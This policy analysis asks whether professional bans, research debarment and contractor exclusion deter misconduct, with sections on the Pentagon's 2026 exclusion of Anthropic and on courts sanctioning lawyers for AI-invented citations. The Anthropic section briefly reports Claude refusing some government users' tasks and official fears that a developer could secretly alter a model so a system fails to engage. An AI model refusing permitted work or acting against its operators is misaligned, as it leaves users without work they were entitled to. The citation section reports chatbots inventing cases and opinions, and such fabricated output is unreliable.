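The NRC barred the engineer for one year, starting immediately, and gave him 20 days to request a hearing. For a year after the ban ended, he had to report his first nuclear job and explain why the NRC should now trust him. The order came more than four years after the false reply. It was also lenient by the current manual's standards, since even a junior employee would now typically be barred for three years for a violation of the highest significance.

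The NRC licenses the plants, so it could bar him from "NRC-licensed activities" without licensing him, and that phrase made clear which work he had to avoid. Frontier developers in the US and the EU have no such licence, so an AI law would have to define the forbidden work itself, for instance as signing safety reports or as any job on models above a computing threshold. A bar on signing would be easier to enforce, but the offender could keep running the tests and have a colleague sign the reports.

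### Do nuclear bans deter?

The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* describes enforcement as a deterrent, but readers cannot tell from its figures whether the bans deter anyone. In 2024, the agency took 73 escalated enforcement actions, its category for more serious cases, and only one was an order barring someone from nuclear work. That might mean few people deserve a ban, or that the NRC rarely proves intent. The agency took 71 escalated actions in 2025, and 79% of them were violation notices without a fine, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

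The scale of sanctions also has little between a notice and a one-year ban. A notice does the recipient little harm, but a year's ban can take away her livelihood. ExchangeMonitor (2014) reported that the NRC was considering bans of less than a year for this reason, but the 2024 manual still gives one year as the shortest typical length. Officials who think a year is too harsh may settle for a notice.

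Employers can also exclude people. The manual tells staff to consider whether a plant has already recorded someone in an industry database in a way that makes them unlikely to get another nuclear job. If AI developers shared a similar database, a researcher dismissed for faking a safety test would find it harder to move to a rival. Researchers would need a way to challenge false entries, because no regulator would have heard their side.

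### Cutting scientists off from public money

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research funded by public health agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Misconduct means fabricating or falsifying results, or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. The scientist's institution normally investigates first, and ORI then reviews the case. Many cases end in a settlement in which the scientist accepts a penalty. In serious cases, the penalty is usually exclusion from federal grants and contracts, often for about three years. In other cases, scientists may keep their funding if someone supervises their research. An excluded scientist can still work in a privately funded laboratory.

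ORI publishes the names of people under sanction. The list had 38 names in April 2009, according to McCook's *Life After Fraud*. ORI removes names when the penalties end, but other official notices stay online. McCook describes an employer searching for a scientist's name and finding a 20-year-old offence whose penalty lasted three years. A temporary bar can therefore leave a permanent record, even if nobody intended it to.

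Many scientists guilty of misconduct eventually returned to laboratory work, according to a study by Barbara Redman and Jon Merz announced in Wayne State University's *Scientific Misconduct* (2008). Kyle Galbraith (2017) found signs of later research, such as publications or grants, for 134 of 284 researchers (47%) sanctioned by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI). They had received more than $123 million in federal support for that research, according to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief.

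That money probably went to a small minority. According to a reader's comment at Retraction Watch (2017) that cites a table in Galbraith's paper, 17 of the 284 won new NIH funding and 13 kept existing grants. So at least 104 of the 134 who stayed active had no new or continuing NIH grants of their own.

Some of the 284 had received penalties milder than debarment, so the 47% figure does not measure how often people return after debarment. ORI's sanctions did not necessarily end the other 150 careers, because some of those people may have moved to company laboratories that publish little, and some were junior researchers who might have left science anyway.

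### What does a retraction cost?

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws it from the scientific record and usually publishes a reason. A retraction damages the reputation that scientists rely on for jobs and grants, though it doesn't bar them from research. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that after a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% compared with those of similar scientists. Eminent scientists lost more than others did if the cause was misconduct, but not if it was an honest mistake, so other researchers evidently paid attention to the reason.

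*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) followed 14,579 researchers who had papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. Among those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. This figure excludes everyone who was still publishing, so it is not the share of all retracted authors whose careers ended.

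Authors also leave science for other reasons, so Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 authors who had a retraction with similar authors who had none. Those with a retraction stopped publishing earlier. In a separate model that adjusted for experience, field and institution, the rate of leaving was nearly six times as high after a retraction as before it. Authors in the first three years of their publishing careers were especially likely to leave, and the gap between authors with a retraction and their matches grew with the online attention the retraction received.

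Over the next five years, the scientists who kept publishing retained more of their old co-authors than similar scientists did and found more new ones, although the old co-authors who stayed were less senior and less productive. This comparison leaves out the scientists hurt most, who had already stopped publishing.

A retraction is a crude penalty because it also harms authors who did nothing dishonest. Only about a quarter of the papers had been retracted for misconduct other than plagiarism, and another quarter for mistakes. Every co-author shares the stigma, including a student who did not know that someone else had invented the data. If an AI laboratory withdrew a falsified safety report with 30 names on it, the junior engineers could suffer most, even though they could not have prevented the falsification.

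### The price of being caught

These findings show that the consequences of being caught are serious for some scientists, especially beginners, and modest for others. They don't measure whether the threat of sanctions made other scientists more honest, or whether the sanctioned scientists behaved better afterwards. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) described US policy on research misconduct as "largely untested" in its outcomes.

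The threat of being barred may be weak because few offenders are caught. Fanelli (2009) pooled surveys of scientists and found that about 2% admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. NIH money supports roughly 300,000 researchers, so the same rate would mean 6,000 offenders, compared with the 284 people in Galbraith's study, which covered about 25 years. The comparison is rough, since some admissions may concern small adjustments that ORI would not pursue. But if the true chance of a finding is near 5%, Nagin's evidence on certainty suggests that catching more people would deter more misconduct than barring them for longer.

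### A five-year ban for dangerous biology

In May 2025, President Trump extended the threat of a funding ban from fraud to dangerous experiments. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), targets risky gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that could, for example, make it spread more easily. A scientist who breaks the rules can immediately lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Her university can face the same penalties, and the government may treat her violation as the university's own.

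Because the university shares the penalty, it has a strong reason to supervise its laboratories. But officials may hesitate to impose a penalty that also punishes blameless people, as they may under Ball's plan for private regulators.

The order left the details to the White House science office, giving it 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy on risky research that had been due to take effect the day after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June 2025, NIH told institutions to review their projects by the end of the month and report any that met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research (Elliott, 2025). The 120 days ran out in early September 2025 without a new policy. Until scientists know which experiments could lose them five years of funding, the threat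 may deter careful scientists from harmless work while doing little to stop those willing to take risks.

### What happens when a group can expel its members?

Laboratory experiments can test deterrence directly, because the experimenter sees how everyone behaves, including those who are never punished. In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put students in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Each round, students chose how much of an allowance to pay into a common pot. The experimenters increased the pot and split it equally, so the group earned most if everyone paid in their full allowance, but each student earned most by paying in nothing.

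In some groups, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could then vote to expel people. Anyone a majority voted against spent the remaining rounds in a separate group with a smaller allowance. Contributions in these groups rose to nearly 100% of the allowance, well above those in groups that could not expel anyone. The groups expelled only a few members, so most of the improvement came from deterrence rather than from removing selfish people. Contributions dropped in the last round, when expulsion was no longer a threat, much as a career ban does less to deter an auditor who is about to retire.

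Later experiments had similar results. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010) found that the power to expel members raised contributions, and that total earnings rose even though the groups got smaller. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatás and colleagues (2015) excluded whoever contributed least. Contributions quickly approached the maximum when the result depended on the group's average effort. When it depended on the weakest member's effort, exclusion worked well only if the others received the excluded person's share. AI safety may sometimes resemble this second case, since one careless developer could cause a disaster however careful the rest are.

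These are the clearest results in favour of exclusion, but the experiments made exclusion unusually easy. Everyone could see what everyone else had done, the penalty came within minutes, and an expelled student had no equally good group to join. An AI researcher who falsifies a test may never be found out, and if she is, another laboratory may be willing to hire her.

### He Jiankui's return

The best-known ban on a scientist is China's ban on He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the authorities had also barred him for life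 from work in assisted reproduction, from applying for public research money and from seeking approval to use human genetic material.

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022, and by the end of the year he was setting up a laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. In 2023 he proposed new research on editing embryos, first in mice, to prevent Alzheimer's disease. That same year, a private university in Wuhan made him head of a genetic medicine institute.

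China may have enforced the bans despite his return, because they closed off fertility clinics and state grants but left room for other research with private money. A bar that narrow might be enough to stop him from creating more gene-edited babies, but it was badly drafted if the purpose was to keep him out of genetics. The scope of an AI ban would matter in the same way, since someone barred from training frontier models might still be free to design the algorithms for them.

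The case provides little evidence about general deterrence, because He also went to prison and scientists around the world condemned him. The scandal alone evidently did not deter everyone. In June 2019, after He's dismissal but before the trial, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he was considering implanting edited embryos too.

### Can a barred person just move?

A national order deals fairly well with workers who change employers. For example, a ban from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers every nuclear plant in the country and can require the worker to tell prospective employers about it.

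Bans are harder to enforce when people move between countries. BioSpace's *Do Scientific Fraudsters Deserve A Second Chance?* describes a scientist who had 13 papers retracted over manipulated images in 2011, while working in Germany. A German funding body barred her that year. She later won a grant from Cancer Research UK at the University of Manchester. The German ban may have expired by then, but it would not have bound a British charity even if it were still in force.

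Immigration officials can stop offenders only if they know what to look for. In February 2023, Hong Kong gave He Jiankui a visa meant for talented workers. It cancelled the visa within hours of his announcement that he had received it, saying it suspected him of making false statements. It then began asking applicants about criminal convictions.

China keeps a national database of serious research dishonesty, and a record there could follow an AI researcher from one Chinese institution to another. China's 2023 rules on ethics review cover AI, and separate rules from 2022 count lying to get an ethics approval, or forging one, as research dishonesty. Serious cases can go into the database and lead to a funding ban. It is less clear what would happen to someone who skipped the review, because the 2022 rules don't name that offence, although they have a catch-all category. Employers in London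 or San Francisco have no duty to check the database.

A ban can lose most of its deterrent effect if the person barred can work abroad. The AI auditor in the earlier examples would lose about $2.3 million from a lifetime bar. If she could move abroad within six months and earn as much as before, she would lose only about $150,000 plus the cost of moving. A 10% chance of the bar would then deter her from misconduct that gained her up to about $15,000, compared with $232,000 if she could not move.

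Few barred researchers could easily move abroad, because visas, family and language keep many people at home and most of the best-paid frontier AI jobs are in a handful of countries. If those countries recognised each other's bans, a barred researcher would have few good places left to go. The countries would first have to agree on what counts as misconduct. If one government barred a researcher for publishing safety findings without permission, another might consider that researcher a whistleblower.

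A ban could also increase the danger, because a skilled researcher who can't work under supervision at home might take her knowledge to a country or company with weaker rules. If she can still be trusted under supervision, a regulator could instead require retraining and checks on her work. The Office of Research Integrity has described one retraining scheme, the RePAIR programme, set up to give intensive training to researchers who had, for example, fabricated data. By Allensworth and Gallagher's reasoning, the programme would not suit a researcher who had knowingly hidden a catastrophic risk.

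## Does barring companies from public contracts deter them?

When a regulator bars one employee, the company can hire another, but a government can try to change how the company itself behaves by threatening its sales. US agencies can stop buying from any supplier, whether or not it holds a licence, so they could use this sanction against AI developers under existing law.

### How federal debarment works

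Under *Subpart 9.4* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most US government purchasing, an official can debar a company that a court has found liable for offences such as fraud, bribery or making false statements. Without a court judgment, the official can debar a company for a serious breach of a government contract, or for any other cause serious enough to affect its "present responsibility", if the evidence shows that the misconduct probably happened.

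A company is presently responsible, roughly, if the government can trust it now. The regulation does not define the term, and Justia (2025) reproduces a rule notice in which a commenter asked for a definition. Once a cause for debarment exists, the company has to prove that it is responsible. Its case is stronger if it reported the misconduct itself, cooperated with investigators, disciplined those involved and improved its controls.

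Suppose two AI developers each sell the government a model with a falsified safety test. One reports the falsification, dismisses the manager who ordered it and hires outsiders to repeat its tests. The other denies everything until investigators find the original results. The first might avoid debarment, while the second could expect to be barred.

A debarment should generally last no more than three years, and officials cannot extend it solely because of the original facts. The company gets a notice with reasons and 30 days to respond before the official decides, but it generally cannot receive new contracts in the meantime. Suspension also blocks new contracts immediately, but only temporarily, while an investigation or court case continues. It requires only "adequate evidence", such as an indictment, and normally ends within 18 months unless legal proceedings have begun.

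Debarment and suspension apply across the executive branch, but agencies can continue existing contracts, and an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, officials can also decide not to exclude a company even when they have grounds to exclude it.

The regulation allows exclusion only to protect the government, not to punish. A purchasing official acts as a buyer avoiding an unreliable seller, and leaves punishment to the courts. On this view, a company that has reformed should be able to win contracts again, however bad its past conduct. The line between protection and punishment is less clear in practice, because officials must also base the length of a debarment on the seriousness of its cause, as a judge would with a sentence. The prospect of losing three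 years of government sales can deter a company whatever the official's purpose.

### The World Bank's version

The World Bank debars companies for fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction in projects it finances. Under its standard sanction, debarment with conditional release, a company is barred for a minimum period, often three years, and stays barred until the bank's integrity compliance officer accepts that it has met the conditions for release. These usually include an effective compliance programme. An ordinary US debarment, by contrast, ends on a set date.

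In 2010 the World Bank and four regional development banks agreed to recognise each other's public debarments of more than a year. This makes the threat of debarment much stronger for a construction firm that works in many poor countries, because one bribe can get it barred by all five lenders.

In 2013 the World Bank barred a subsidiary of the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin, along with more than 100 affiliates, for up to ten years. The main allegation was a conspiracy to bribe officials over a bridge in Bangladesh. The company met the conditions for early release, and the bank lifted the ban in 2021. Before then, a Canadian court acquitted three men accused of the bribery after the judge excluded wiretap evidence. The bank needs to show only that misconduct is more likely than not, so it can bar a company even when prosecutors cannot win a conviction.

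A similar agreement between governments could keep an AI developer that falsified safety tests from selling to another country's ministries instead. Conditional release from a ban would also suit AI, because a government could require the developer to have outsiders repeat its evaluations before it could sell to that government again. But a company can write an impressive compliance manual without changing how it treats engineers who report failed tests.

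### Deterrence and competition

*An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (Auriol and Søreide, 2017) argues that debarment can deter bribery but can also reduce competition and make collusion easier.

The deterrent depends on how much the company earns from government contracts. If they bring in $100 million a year in profit, a three-year bar would cost the company about $272 million at a 5% discount rate. A 10% chance of the bar would then deter misconduct that gained the company up to about $27 million. A company that doesn't sell to the government or plan to would lose nothing from a bar.

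Barring a company from public contracts can raise the price the government pays, because fewer companies compete. Suppose three companies bid for a job that would cost them $80 million, $90 million and $100 million. The cheapest wins by bidding just under $90 million. If the government bars it, the second company can win by bidding just under $100 million, so taxpayers pay about $10 million more on every such contract.

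The two remaining companies might also agree to take turns winning at an even higher price. Each would then win half of the contracts, rather than the third it would win in a three-company scheme, so each would have more to lose by undercutting the other and ending the arrangement.

*Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo, 2021) reports on laboratory auctions in which the threat of debarment reduced collusion and lowered bids. But when a bidder was excluded, the others bid higher, which suggests that they found it easier to keep prices up without an explicit agreement. The experiment is good evidence that the threat can deter collusion, although the participants had much less at stake than a company does.

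There is little good evidence on whether companies behave better after being debarred. Comparing them with companies that kept their contracts can mislead, because officials tend to spare companies that have already reformed. Szerman's *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment* found that debarred companies in Brazil cut jobs and were more likely to close, and that their workers' earnings fell. Debarment clearly hurts, but much of the harm falls on employees who may have had nothing to do with the corruption.

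In a 2009 investigation, the US Government Accountability Office found that some excluded businesses were still receiving federal money, sometimes because they had used a different identity and sometimes because officials had failed to check the exclusion list. The Army debarred a German company whose president had tried to ship potential nuclear equipment to North Korea, then paid the company more than $4 million in one year under an existing contract.

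To stop debarred companies from returning under a new identity, *Subpart 9.4* treats a company founded after a debarment as an affiliate if it has the same or similar owners, managers or main employees. Officials can extend the ban to the new company, but they have to name it and let it respond. This would work better against a frontier developer than against a small auditor, because five auditors could start a new firm in a week, but a developer could hardly move its data centres and thousands of staff to a new company unnoticed.

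### Suppliers too important to bar

Barring a company from public contracts also hurts the government if it has no other good supplier. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999) found in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* that large defence contractors lost less of their share value after fraud allegations than smaller ones did. Investors apparently expected the Pentagon to keep buying from the large contractors. If executives expect this too, the threat of being barred is weakest for the suppliers the government needs most.

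Siemens, for example, agreed in 2008 to pay about $1.6 billion to US and German authorities over bribery around the world. In the US it pleaded guilty to accounting offences rather than bribery, and kept its federal contracts. The World Bank was somewhat stricter, and Siemens agreed not to bid for the bank's projects for two years.

Frontier AI could present the same difficulty, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. To replace a barred company's model, an agency would have to test another, rebuild the software around it and obtain security approvals. If a ban left only two suppliers, each would know that the government would struggle if it lost another. An agency could reduce this dependence by keeping at least two developers' models approved and ready for each important use, although this would cost more.

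One alternative to a ban is a settlement with monitoring. After BP agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts in November 2012. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014 in return for a five-year agreement that included an independent auditor. Such an agreement keeps the supplier available and lets outsiders check its conduct for longer than a typical debarment would last. But the government must be willing to exclude the company if it breaks the agreement, and it may not be if the company was too important to bar the first time. There are also few qualified monitors for AI, and many of them might want the developer as a client later.

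Another option is to bar only part of a company. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing rocket units that had obtained a competitor's documents, while the rest of Boeing kept selling to the Pentagon. The suspension lasted about 20 months, and the Air Force made exceptions for some launches. A narrow bar spares employees who weren't involved, but a company may be able to move the work to another unit.

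A frontier developer would be hard to divide this way, since the same model may serve its consumer, business and government customers. The federal rules also let officials limit a bar to particular products. If a developer had falsified the tests for one model, the government could refuse that model until an independent evaluator had repeated them. That would protect the government, but it would deter little if the developer could sell the government its previous model at the same price.

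### The exclusion of Anthropic

The US government's most prominent exclusion of an AI developer arose from a dispute about how far a developer may restrict military use of its model, not from a safety violation.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for AI surveillance.

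On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, saying he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed within days, under two laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reported that no US company had publicly received such a designation before.

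The contract was small for a frontier developer. At $100 million a year, it would be 0.2% of $50 billion, OpenAI's annualized revenue in late November. Anthropic stood to lose more from its other customers. It estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

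Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) set aside one designation, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning, which differs from Lin's on almost every point.

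| Question | California court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law cover? | The risk that an "adversary" sabotages or subverts a system | The risk that "any person" sabotages or "otherwise manipulate[s]" a product |
| Did Anthropic fit? | No, because it stated its restrictions openly | Yes, because it trained restrictions into Claude, whatever its motive |
| Would a milder measure have been enough? | The Pentagon never showed that it had considered one | The Pentagon could reasonably choose a "clean break" |
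| When was notice due? | Before the exclusion, because there was no emergency | Afterwards was acceptable, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The first two differences come partly from the wording of the two laws. The last three are harder to reconcile, because both courts judged much the same conduct by the same officials in the same week.

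Both designations are still in dispute to some degree, but only the second is in force, so contractors still have to comply with it. The California court permanently blocked the first, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on the second designation. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

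### Grounds, evidence and review

Companies are ordinarily debarred for wrongdoing, but the law that the appeals court applied requires only a risk. The government's supporters think this standard is right for military systems. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of essential technology. If software does not carry out a commander's order in battle, the commander has the same problem whether the developer acted out of malice or conscience. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority was also concerned that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

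Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied in her dissent that Congress had written the law to stop hostile acts such as sabotage. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. The National Law Review adds that the ruling could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

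Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. Lin said so, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. They disagree over whether the government can also stop contractors from using the company's products in their defence work. The Pentagon argues that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from systems that contractors build for it. Lin noted that ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies and that the Pentagon had not explained why those rules were inadequate.

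The evidence was weak by the standards of ordinary debarment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. He warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped defending that claim after Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

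The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. The appeals court found this kind of concern reasonable and pointed out that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. Lin had considered one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that any AI vendor could tamper with a future model, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic. A defender of the designation could answer that Anthropic had a motive its competitors lacked, because only it had insisted on these limits.

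Under ordinary debarment, Anthropic would still have been barred from new federal contracts as soon as officials proposed the ban. But it would have received the allegations and had 30 days to correct the mistake about access before a final decision, and the ban would generally have ended within three years. The Pentagon had already decided on the designation when it notified Anthropic, and the designation had no end date. Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider, but the department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

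Outside review was slow and uneven. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her within a month, but the appeals court refused in April to do the same. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasoning that one company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" while the country was in an active military conflict. Judges are likely to defer whenever the government cites national security, so a company can't count on a court to step in quickly, even when the government's case is weak.

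The exclusion may well deter other companies from keeping safety restrictions that the government dislikes, rather than from breaking safety rules. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the exclusion would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A law that barred developers for safety violations could guard against this by listing the violations, requiring someone other than the contract negotiator to assess the evidence, and giving the company a hearing before any non-urgent ban. It could also state that openly declared limits on a model's use are not grounds for exclusion, though the government could still buy a model without them.

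## Have sanctions for misusing AI changed behaviour so far?

Courts have punished one kind of AI misuse often enough for researchers to study the results. Since 2023, lawyers in many countries have filed court papers citing cases that an AI system invented. Judges have fined them, reported them to licensing authorities and sometimes stopped them from practising. Unlike AI developers, these lawyers need a licence to work, and it can be taken away. The violation is also unusually easy to prove, because anyone with a legal database can look up whether a case exists.

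### From a $5,000 fine to suspension

The first well-known case was Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers relied on precedents that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline and the court questioned these precedents, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

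The client lost because the claim was filed too late. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that the lawyers could have used real law to make a credible case for extending the deadline, but wasted the chance.

The largest US penalty so far came from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Three briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the lead lawyer tried to hide them by deleting the fakes and refiling his argument. The judge ordered him to pay a fine and about $80,000 towards the other side's legal fees, and a second lawyer to pay $14,000 in fees. The judge also permanently dismissed the client's $12 million claim, partly because she may have produced the fake citations herself.

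The judge calculated the $15,500 fine from the number of fake citations and quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Fining lawyers for each fake gives a lawyer who has already invented one case some reason not to invent another. The judge also sent his decision to the Oregon State Bar, which can discipline lawyers.

Other courts have barred lawyers directly. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi found AI-invented citations in both sides' briefs in a fee dispute. She removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two from her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. In November the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over submissions full of fake and irrelevant citations, according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026).

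The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers for six months in June 2026. They had blamed problems in their briefs on typing mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI might be responsible, but the court found similar problems in other briefs they had filed. The Board of Immigration Appeals soon suspended one of them from the immigration courts and from practice before the Department of Homeland Security (*Matter of Mike Singh SETHI*, 2026), which closes off much of an immigration lawyer's remaining work.

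The harshest sanctions tend to be for more than misusing AI. Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026 for dishonesty about four cases invented by AI. But she had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The case therefore doesn't show that a lawyer would be suspended for four fake citations alone.

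Even a modest penalty can restrict later work if it leaves a record. A federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned the Florida lawyer T. Michael Morgan in 2025 over motions citing eight invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge cited that sanction in refusing him permission to appear in an unrelated case.

### How often do courts punish the lawyers they catch?

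Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes decisions in the database if a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. He also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted the US entries that involved a lawyer. It found four in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

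Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) cautions that Charlotin has not fully documented how the cases are collected. But his database, which listed 1,058 US cases in early June 2026, is not the only evidence of growth. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 889 decisions carrying a warning about hallucinated citations on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, the two main legal research services. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), which analysed court orders, found that caught misuse had increased sevenfold in 2025.

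Many of the lawyers in the database received only a warning. Vaquill AI found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer, or 20%, recorded a professional sanction. Only 158 entries included a dollar figure. The median was $3,000, and some of those payments were legal fees rather than fines.

Langham (2026) took figures from the same database in July and described them as an ongoing crackdown in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. The percentages in the table, calculated from those figures, suggest that no crackdown was under way.

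| US cases in the database | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Involving people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases that ended in a monetary sanction fell by half, and the share with a referral fell by more. People representing themselves made up about 60% of cases in both years, so a change in who was caught doesn't explain the drop. Part of the drop may disappear as courts finish the 2026 cases, because the database includes orders that only ask a lawyer to explain a citation. But nothing in the figures suggests that lawyers caught in 2026 were more likely to be punished than those caught in 2025.

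### Did the sanctions fail?

Rodriguez studied 50 federal cases under Rule 11, which requires lawyers to make a reasonable check that existing law supports their arguments. Judges imposed sanctions in more than 40 of them. Individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500, and orders to pay the other side's fees reached $85,567.75. The sample leaves out cases that ended with only a warning, so it overstates how likely punishment is.

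Judges also applied different standards. When a judge considers sanctions without a request from the other side, most federal appeals courts require only that the lawyer acted unreasonably. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. A lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, cited three fake cases that Cohen had given him, but avoided sanctions under that standard because the judge found he had been extremely careless at most. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority declined to punish false citations but a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

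Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and proposes that Rule 11 apply the same reasonableness standard everywhere. Judges could then award legal fees on their own initiative, and lawyers could no longer escape sanctions by withdrawing fake citations within 21 days.

The evidence for failure is that cases keep increasing and that several judges have written that earlier penalties did not work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, also treat the growth in cases as a challenge to the idea that sanctions would make people more careful. But a rising count can't show what would have happened without sanctions, as a hypothetical example illustrates:

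| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share containing an invented case | 2% | 1% |
| Filings containing an invented case | 200 | 500 |
| Share of those that courts catch | 10% | 20% |
| Cases in the database | 20 | 100 |

The database count rises fivefold even though lawyers have become twice as careful.

Lawyers' use of AI has almost certainly grown since 2023. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work for at least one purpose. Detection of fake citations has probably improved too. According to the ABA Journal, judges have begun to criticise lawyers who fail to report an opponent's fake citations, and in at least two cases refused to award them legal fees or other relief, which gives lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations.

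The AI tools changed too. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had been the free default in ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early models invented about 25% of their citations. The best version from mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations in each document. A lawyer who switched from the 2024 model to GPT-5.1 could therefore file more fake cases while being just as careful.

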